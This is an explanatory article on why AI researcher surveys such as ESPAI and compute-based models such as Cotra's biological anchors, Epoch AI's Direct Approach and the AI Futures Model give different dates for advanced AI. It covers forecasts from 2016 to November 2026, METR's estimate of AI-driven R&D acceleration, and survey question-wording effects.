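# Why surveys of AI researchers and compute-based models give different dates for advanced AI

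## How a survey and a compute model each produce a date

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do the work that people do come mainly from surveys and compute-based models. In a survey, AI researchers give their own estimates. A compute-based model compares the amount of computation, or "compute", needed to train such a system with the amount somebody could afford to buy in each coming year. The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication.

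Surveys of AI researchers and compute-based models disagree, often by decades. In the 2023 round of the best-known survey, its largest, the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. A model that the research group Epoch AI released the same year gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2029. The term means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

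### Curves and medians

A survey and a compute model each produce a curve that shows, for every future year, the probability that advanced AI will have arrived by then. The curve starts near zero and can only rise. The median date is taken from this curve, as the year in which it crosses 50%. The curve need not reach 100%. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, it is at 91% in 2100, and the remaining 9% is the probability that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

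Two probability curves with the same median can give very different dates at other probabilities. Epoch AI's curve passes 10% in 2025, 50% in 2029 and 90% in 2084. Brendan Halstead's curve in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also has a median of 2029, but passes 10% in 2027 and 90% in 2050. Halstead is forecasting a narrower event, the automation of coding, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The 90% dates are 34 years apart, but the curves differ by only about five percentage points in 2050, because a small change in probability moves the date a long way where a curve is nearly flat.

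The survey's late dates are sensitive to small shifts in opinion. The curve for all occupations climbs from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, about half a percentage point a year, so a shift of five percentage points in the respondents' average opinion would move that median by roughly a decade. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, urges people to quote two points on the curve instead of the median alone. For the all-tasks question, those might be 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110, a spread that the median of 2047 does not show.

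### The survey

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 round.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of people who had recently published in leading AI venues, namely five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). It found email addresses for 20,066 of them and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of those with working addresses answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and only some of its questions are about dates.

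Some respondents get a question about tasks and others get one about occupations. The task question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question is about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that suitable machines "could be built".

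In both versions, respondents are told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". If a hospital kept its surgeons for thirty years after a machine could replace them, that would not delay either date.

The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, also comes with an instruction to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This makes the HLMI date conditional. A researcher who sees a fair chance of a war or a ban halting research should leave that chance out, which ought to make their answer somewhat earlier than their overall forecast. Compute modellers often set disruption aside too. Lifland and colleagues state that their dates hold if developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

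Each survey respondent supplies three points on a probability curve, either by naming the years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% or by giving probabilities for three set years. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points and average the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. It is based on 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. A few people typed "never" or "infinity". In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that they entered such answers as 100 million years and that the exact figure made no difference.

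The headline date may therefore be one that a typical researcher would not endorse. In an invented example, three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 9% and 80%. The mean is 30%, although two of the three think it unlikely. Adamczewski found this kind of skew in the real answers. Grace and colleagues take the mean of the curves at each year, and taking the median instead lowers the probabilities for early years and raises them for later ones. He is quite unsure which is better. The choice of the gamma distribution affects the combined result much less, even though a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points and respondents never saw the curves that analysts fitted to their answers.

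The averaging also hides how much the respondents disagree. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the 15th-percentile answer was 4% and the 85th-percentile answer was 75%. So the width of a survey curve reflects both each researcher's uncertainty and the disagreement between researchers.

### The compute calculation

A compute-based model starts from what money can buy. Three quantities multiply:

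*effective compute available = spending on a training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency*

The last term accounts for better methods, which get the same result from less calculation. A method that needs half the calculation counts as a doubling of compute, and the total after this adjustment is called "effective compute". Epoch AI's inputs include a cost of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for hardware. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before adjusting for later algorithms.

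The modeller then projects each factor forward. In Epoch AI's model, spending grows quickly until it nears a ceiling somewhere between about 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. The projection for algorithms starts from an estimate that efficiency in computer vision had been improving by a factor of about 2.5 (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year. Algorithmic gains also have a ceiling.

The modeller compares this supply with the requirement, the effective compute that training the system would take. Nobody knows the requirement, so the modeller gives it a probability distribution, usually one that spans many orders of magnitude. The arrival date is the first year in which supply passes the requirement. To get a curve, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing fresh values for the uncertain inputs each time. The probability for 2040 is the share of runs in which supply has passed the requirement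 by then. In some runs the requirement is high and the ceilings are low, so supply takes many decades to pass the requirement or never does, which is probably why the end of the curve is so flat. Epoch AI cautions that extrapolative models like this one can overstate the likelihood of especially long timelines.

Because the factors multiply, it is easiest to count in orders of magnitude and find the date by dividing the shortfall in compute by its yearly growth. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the requirement is 10³² FLOP and this year's supply is 10²⁵, a shortfall of seven orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling, the shortfall closes in 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 years. If it grows by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the shortfall closes in 28 years.

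Uncertainty about the compute requirement makes the date uncertain too. A modeller might give a 10% chance that the shortfall is three orders of magnitude or less, 50% that it is seven or less and 90% that it is fifteen or less. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the curve passes those three probabilities after 6, 14 and 30 years. An error in the growth rate stretches or shrinks the whole curve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year (about 0.56 orders of magnitude) in an influential 2020 model, whereas Epoch AI's later data put the growth at 10.7-fold (about 1.03 orders). The seven-order shortfall takes between 12 and 13 years to close at the lower rate and just under 7 at the higher.

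### What sets the requirement

Compute models treat the supply of compute in much the same way, but modellers have had to invent ways to estimate how much compute advanced AI would require. Their methods for doing this are quite different.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). In her main family of estimates, she assumes a neural network that runs on about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her central figure for the human brain, and extrapolates how much data it would take to train a network of that size with 2020 methods. The result depends heavily on the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience the network needs to get one useful lesson. Her median requirement runs from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones. If the compute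 available for training grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that difference of seven orders of magnitude shifts the date by 14 years.

Cotra gave 30% of her weight to medium horizons, 20% to short and 15% to long. She gave 10% to an estimate based on the human genome, 10% to one based on all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, and 5% to one based on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. The last 10% covers the possibility that the true requirement exceeds all of these. She also removed the lowest values, because if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained such a system already. Such a wide range is unlikely to give a precise median. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, finds the method useful but agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has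 heard.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, described in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), starts from scaling laws rather than biology. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how a language model's errors shrink as it gets more parameters and data. As the errors shrink, the model's text becomes harder to tell from a person's. The method estimates how much compute it takes before an expert judge would need to read at least a scientific paper's worth of text to spot the difference. In the version behind the 2029 median, Epoch AI sets that length at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also assumes that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge would. This lowers the requirement a good deal, because a model that has to fool people for 5,300 tokens only has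 to fool the ideal judge for 100. The resulting estimate is a soft upper bound, since there may be a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers, so Epoch AI shifts the distribution towards lower values.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that starts from what AI systems can already do. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would give up its human programmers to keep. The original version relied on "time horizons", the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. The modellers extrapolate how the horizon grows with effective compute until it reaches the length they think an Automated Coder needs, and they take the effective compute at that point as the requirement for building one. This extrapolation is fragile. METR's *A simpler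 AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that changing just one of the model's 33 parameters, which governs whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland and colleagues concede the weakness, and in August 2026 they added two other ways of setting the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at those companies. A simplified version of the uplift method uses Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates, which are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings and takes about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. In the full model, all three methods give similar dates, which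 the forecasters find somewhat encouraging.

Compute models rely on opinion as well as measurement. Cotra's weights are her own judgement. Epoch AI took its figures for the length of text and the slowness of human judges from a poll of its own staff, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each choose how much to trust each of their three methods. Survey respondents can estimate the year directly, by any reasoning they choose, whereas modellers have to estimate the model's inputs and calculate the year from them.

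Four explanations could account for the gap between the two kinds of date, and several can be true at once. The wording of the survey questions may be responsible, since researchers give quite different dates when asked the same question in a different form. The two kinds of date may also refer to different events, some of which should come well before others. Perhaps most of the surveyed researchers have never worked through the compute argument and would give different dates if they had. Or perhaps they know the argument but doubt that more compute and steadily better algorithms will be enough to produce advanced AI.

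## The dates side by side, 2016 to 2026

Around 2020, surveys and compute models gave similar dates for machines that can do every task, but the dates have since diverged. The table below lists the main forecasts from oldest to newest, and its last column shows the number of years from each forecast to its median date.

All but one of the survey dates are AI Impacts' aggregate forecasts. The other comes from a late-2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which asked about machines able to do almost every task that people do. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave a preliminary HLMI date of 2059, which later became 2060.

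The compute-side dates are of two kinds. Some are model outputs, such as Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050. Others are a forecaster's overall judgement, which draws on models and whatever else the forecaster knows. These include Cotra's 2022 median of about 2040 and the date Karnofsky gave in *AI Timelines* (2021). For the AI Futures Model, the earliest dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published model outputs and their overall judgement separately.

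| Made in | Forecast | Event | 10% date | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ESPAI, 352 researchers | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2016 | ESPAI, same round | FAOL | 2036 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, survey | Almost every task | – | 2060 | 41 |
| 2020 | Cotra, model output | Transformative AI | before 2036 | about 2050 | 30 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky, overall judgement | Transformative AI | before 2036 | about 2060 | 39 |
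| 2022 | ESPAI, 738 researchers | HLMI | – | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 | ESPAI, same round | FAOL | – | 2164 | 142 |
| 2022 | Cotra, overall judgement | Transformative AI | – | about 2040 | 18 |
| 2023 | Epoch AI's Direct Approach, model output | Transformative AI | 2025 | 2029 | 6 |
| 2023 | ESPAI, 2,778 researchers | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2023 | ESPAI, same round | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 93 |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo, using the AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | – | late 2029 | 4 |
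| Late 2025 | Lifland, using the AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | – | early 2032 | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | – | mid-2028 | 2 |
| Early 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | – | mid-2030 | 4 |
| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo, overall judgement | Automated Coder | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | 1 |
| Aug 2026 | Halstead, overall judgement | Automated Coder | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | 2 |
| Aug 2026 | Lifland, overall judgement | Automated Coder | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | 3 |
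| Nov 2026 | AI Futures Model, output after METR's report | SAR | – | Feb 2027 | under 1 |
| Nov 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, overall judgement | SAR | – | in 2027 | about 1 |

The last two rows concern the "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR). AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

### How the gap has grown

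In 2020 Cotra's date was 2050, about ten years earlier than the 2060 date from Zhang and colleagues' respondents. Karnofsky read her report as giving a 50% chance by 2055, five years before the survey date. The 2016 median for the question about occupations was 2138, 88 years later than Cotra's date.

By 2022 Cotra had moved to 2040 while the HLMI median was still 2060, so the gap had doubled to 20 years. The FAOL median was 2164, 124 years after Cotra's date and the widest gap in the table between forecasts from the same year. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI median was 2047, 7 years after Cotra's 2040, and the FAOL median was 2116, 76 years after it. But Epoch AI's model had by then produced a median of 2029, 18 years before HLMI and 87 before FAOL.

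The survey date moved 13 years earlier between 2019 and 2023, but the model date moved 21 years earlier, which widened the gap between them from 10 years to 18. Part of the model date's shift comes from the difference between Cotra's method and Epoch AI's.

The latest forecast, 2027, is 20 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI and 89 years earlier than its date for FAOL. Both gaps are probably too large, because the survey is three years older than the forecast. AI Impacts put "sooner than we thought" in the title of its report on the one later round, in 2024, which suggests that researchers' dates have moved earlier again. SAR is also a narrower event than HLMI. A closer match is the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving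 before 2028. The middle of that range puts the median at about the end of 2027, so using TED-AI instead of SAR changes the gap with HLMI by less than a year.

A gap of about twenty years matters more now than it did in 2022. That year, the researchers' HLMI date was about twice as far off as Cotra's, at 38 years against 18. In 2023 it was four times as far off as Epoch AI's, at 24 years against 6. Somebody planning a career or a law could have treated both 2022 dates as "in a few decades", but that is hard to do with the 2023 dates.

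The gap nearly disappears at the early end of the curves. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two years after Epoch AI's 10% date for transformative AI. In Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts, the 10% dates for an Automated Coder also fall in 2027. But by 2047, the survey and Epoch AI curves are about 35 percentage points apart, with the survey's at 50% and Epoch AI's at roughly 85%.

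The gap between the survey's HLMI and FAOL medians is wider than any gap between the HLMI median and the models' dates. The FAOL median was 77 years later than the HLMI median in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023, although the two questions seem to describe much the same achievement. Whether the surveys and the models ever agreed therefore depends on which survey question is compared with the models.

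### Whether the early agreement was independent confirmation

In 2021 the surveys and the compute models could be seen as supporting each other, since they shared no inputs and gave similar answers. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Cotra had written her report, put the probability of advanced AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He remarked that these figures "aren't too far off from what AI researchers seem to predict". He gave the similarity limited weight, using it mainly to show that he was not contradicting an expert consensus, and added that there were signs the researchers "aren't thinking too hard about the matter".

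In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a reply to Cotra's report, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, cited the writer Charles Platt's old observation that forecasters put strong AI about thirty years after the date of their forecast. Cotra's 2020 model fit this pattern, with a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky argued that a model with so many uncertain inputs tends to reproduce the customary answer, because the modeller keeps adjusting it until the result looks reasonable. If he is right, a survey and a model could agree merely because both reflect the same custom.

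Karnofsky's date is poor evidence of independent agreement, whether or not Yudkowsky's argument is right. He reached it by combining several lines of evidence, and the first on his list is the expert survey, so some of the agreement comes from using the survey as an input.

Cotra's date is a better test because her inputs include the computing power of the brain and the price of hardware, which no survey respondent supplied. But she chose the weights for her estimates of the compute requirement herself, so her sense of what is reasonable could have strongly influenced the result.

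The two forecasts also differed more than their medians did. In Karnofsky's summary, the survey implied about a 20% chance of arrival by 2036 and 70% by 2100, while Cotra's model gave more than 10% and about 80%. The researchers thus put higher odds than the model on both arrival by 2036 and arrival after this century. Karnofsky also notes that a minority of respondents, who were asked "slightly differently phrased questions", gave much later dates.

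A method could give a result far from the customary date. Another report on Karnofsky's list estimates the chance of transformative AI using only how long people have been trying to build it, how much they have invested, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Its central estimates are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Open Philanthropy published this report alongside Cotra's, which is some evidence against the idea that its researchers were all aiming for an estimate of thirty years.

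Platt's observation roughly fits the forecasts made up to 2021, when the medians for transformative AI and for all tasks were between 30 and 45 years ahead, though "thirty years away" is slightly low for them. A forecaster following the custom in 2023 would have said 2053, but the researchers said 2047 that year and Epoch AI's model gave 2029. Every compute-side forecast since 2022 has been less than twenty years ahead. Custom cannot explain these later dates, though it might explain Cotra's first one.

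Between 2020 and 2022, however, Cotra's median moved ten years earlier, while the researchers' HLMI date was 2060 in both 2019 and 2022. If the surveys and the models had been tracking the same facts, the same news should have moved them by similar amounts. Their early agreement therefore looks more like a coincidence between two rough guesses than independent confirmation.

The two sides are also not fully separate today, because a compute model's date already contains some expert opinion. When explaining its early 2026 forecasts, the AI Futures Project said that respected researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research soon, and counted this as some evidence for short timelines. Lifland and colleagues report that in August Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for coding uplift than the data suggested to him, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. These influences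 are small, and the people consulted are not a random sample of conference authors.

### What moved the survey dates

The median date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, going from 2061 to 2060. The estimated wait therefore fell from 45 years to 38, which means that progress was about as fast as researchers had expected.

Then the date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts puts the interval between them at fourteen months, so the passage of time accounts for only about one of the 14 years by which HLMI came closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months, and the obvious explanation is that these systems could do things researchers had expected to take longer.

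The FAOL date moved more, and less steadily. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164, then 48 years earlier in 2023, to 2116, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Researchers' expectations about jobs probably did not swing that far in opposite directions. Small shifts in opinion move this date a long way, and a different set of respondents could too. The 2023 fall is more credible because the HLMI date fell at the same time.

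The survey's earlier dates may be too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

If *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is right about this, a more representative sample would give later dates and widen the gap with the compute-based models.

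### What moved the model dates

Cotra changed her forecast in 2022 partly because she was dating a less demanding milestone than in 2020. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off a transformation. She had also grown more optimistic about training on short tasks, which required the least compute of her main estimates. Epoch AI's later data also supported an earlier date, because effective compute was growing much faster than her model had assumed.

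The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier within months of releasing its model. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributes this mostly to faster progress on coding tasks. The forecasters had assumed that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 5.5 months. After tests of newer systems, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

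Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability. He cut them from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. So around a third of his shift came from changing his mind about what the milestone requires, and most of the rest came from measurements.

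### METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration

The largest revision of 2026 followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its staff spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

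The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places results from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports their tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7.

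This kind of acceleration would bring the compute-based date forward. If effective compute grows 1.7 times as fast, a shortfall that would otherwise take 14 years to close takes a little over 8. If better AI then speeds up research further, the growth rate keeps rising and the date moves even earlier.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress in capabilities comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, the whole increase has to come from algorithms. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four leaves three for algorithms, three times their old contribution. If compute contributed only half as much as algorithms, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range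 of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of each. Speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 then takes 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, she raises her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. If this effect compounds as AI improves, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

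The 1.7 estimate depends heavily on the 1.9 figure, and other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If 1.4 were the right figure and AI still accounted for 80% of the excess, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

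The 80% figure is harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of what remains concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that the findings may not apply to messier work. The estimate is a good reason to expect faster progress than a model with a fixed growth rate implies, but it is a weak basis for choosing between early 2027 and mid-2028.

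### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's figure was far outside the AI Futures Project's forecast. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. In response, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. The median date for SAR in those is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most of the other runs.

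This result deserves some caution because it rests on such a small share of the runs. If an observation had less than a 4% chance under a model, something unlikely may have happened, or the model may be wrong. Filtering the runs assumes that something unlikely happened. The forecasters looked for errors in the model but could not reach strong conclusions about where it had gone wrong.

They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027, and staff reports of how much faster they work give mid-2028. A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, and therefore SAR in 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain runaway progress.

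These dates are close together, but most of the methods use data from the same company, and several depend on METR's estimate, so their agreement is open to the same doubt as the agreement of 2021. The paper concludes that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. That is a year or two earlier than Kokotajlo's estimate in August, when he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The change is large for anyone preparing for SAR, but it adds little to the gap with the survey, which was already 18 years in 2023.

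## The case that question wording creates the gap

Much of the gap between researchers' dates and models' dates could come from the way AI Impacts words its survey questions. On this view, researchers have no settled date for advanced AI to compare with a model's. They work one out when asked, and a different wording leads them to a different date. The clearest evidence is that the 2023 survey's headline medians were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), though the two look like the same achievement.

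### All tasks and all occupations

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon or an accountant does. So reaching HLMI either achieves FAOL too or leaves very little still to automate. But FAOL could arrive without HLMI, because plenty of tasks are not part of anybody's job. Every occupation could be automatable while machines were still worse than people at some hobby. FAOL should therefore arrive at the same time as HLMI or a little earlier, and the probability that it has arrived by any given year should be at least as high as HLMI's.

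The researchers' combined curves put the two in the opposite order, with HLMI before FAOL. In Adamczewski's recalculation, HLMI reaches 20% probability in 2031 and 80% in 2110, while FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843.

The difference between tasks and occupations doesn't seem to explain the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between the two debatable, and an occupation is arguably more than a list of tasks, since a nurse also has to decide what to do next and keep a ward running. But deciding and coordinating are tasks too, and HLMI covers every task.

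The gap can't come from who answered either. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so the two groups should hold much the same views. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap appeared in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. Each person saw only one of the questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, and the contradiction appears only between the groups.

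Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and write that they do not know what explains it. They add that the difference would be a framing effect to the extent that the two terms refer to the same event. In a framing effect, people's answers change with how a question describes something.

Two other results from the same survey suggest that FAOL is the outlier. For the first, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. The question didn't mention machines doing every task. A researcher who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years would, at that pace, need another fifteen. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. That should be somewhat too early for every task, because it describes a typical area and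 the slowest area would take longer. But the calculation also ignores acceleration, which would bring the date forward, and most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers.

For the second result, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI. The median answer was 60%. Being vastly better at all professions is a stronger condition than FAOL, which only requires machines to be better and cheaper. Yet adding 30 years to the HLMI median gives 2077. Medians do not add exactly, and the long tail of the HLMI curve would probably push the combined date into the 2080s, but that is still about three decades before 2116. At least those three decades of the 69-year gap are hard to explain as a belief that jobs will be automated long after tasks.

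### What could separate the two answers

AI Impacts says it tests questions on people who explain aloud what they think each one means. It also deliberately keeps several wordings of the same question, because it found in earlier rounds that the wording affects the answers. The two questions therefore differ in known ways, and we can ask how much each difference might matter.

One difference is that only the HLMI group was told to set aside major disruption to science. This could make the FAOL dates later. In 2051 the HLMI curve is slightly above 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%. For disruption to account for the whole difference, researchers would have to expect a roughly 60% chance that a catastrophe or prohibition stops AI research before then. A 10% chance seems more realistic, and that would delay the median by about a decade at most.

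The order of the questions also differs. Respondents in the FAOL group first estimate when four occupations will be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last automated, and estimate a date for that too. They estimate a date for FAOL only after answering these questions. Respondents in the HLMI group don't answer any such questions before estimating a date for HLMI.

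Simple anchoring on the first few answers would not explain late dates for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 round expected AI to outdo truck drivers by 2027 and retail workers by 2031. Having just written down such near dates should, if anything, draw respondents towards an early date for FAOL.

The question about the last occupation is a more likely cause. A respondent who has named a job they expect to take a very long time to automate can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. The changes between survey rounds fit this explanation. Among people who named years for set probabilities, the average date for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the average date for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier. The HLMI average moved only 12 or 13 years. (These averages leave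 out the most extreme answers.) Many people in the FAOL group seem, in effect, to have estimated when one especially hard-to-automate job would be automated.

Respondents often picked jobs close to their own. Grace and colleagues sorted the written answers into standard categories, and the most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Life, physical and social science came next with 77, followed by healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39.

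Support theory, a psychological theory that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, would predict this kind of result. It holds that how likely people judge an event to be depends on how much detail its description brings to mind. "Unpacking" a broad possibility into specific cases usually makes it seem more likely. For example, when people estimate the chance that a death had natural causes, their answer is lower than the total they give to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes one at a time, although the two should be equal.

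FAOL could fail to happen by a given year because machines still can't do surgery, AI research, management, or any other single occupation. The questions that come before FAOL bring individual occupations to mind. Each one that a respondent thinks would resist automation makes it seem more likely that some job will remain, so the respondent gives a later date. The phrase "every task" covers the same work without listing it, so a respondent may picture a generally very capable machine without thinking about the hardest task.

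Answers from a 2016 survey support the idea that specific cases matter, and show that the gap can appear without the word "all". Grace and colleagues broke the answers down by where respondents had been undergraduates. Those from North America expected HLMI in 74 years but the automation of AI research in about 124. Those from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and the automation of AI research in 109. AI research consists of tasks, so it cannot be automated later than every task. Yet asking about this one hard job produced a gap of 50 years in one group and 79 in the other. The respondents from Asia even put the automation of AI research slightly later than that of all occupations, at 109 years against 104, though both figures come from a small number of people.

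Small changes to the survey would test this directly. Half of the FAOL group could skip the questions about particular jobs, and half of the HLMI group could start by naming the task they expect machines to master last. If unpacking is the cause, the first change should make the FAOL date earlier and the second should make the HLMI date later. ESPAI always asks the questions about jobs first, so the existing data cannot separate the effect of question order from the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks.

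If unpacking is responsible, it isn't obvious which date deserves more trust. Researchers who have just thought about surgeons and managers have considered the problem in more detail, which favours 2116. The 2047 date that most people quote might be what researchers say before they have thought of any hard cases. But more detail does not reliably make estimates more accurate, because when people judge the parts of a possibility separately, their probabilities often add up to more than 100%.

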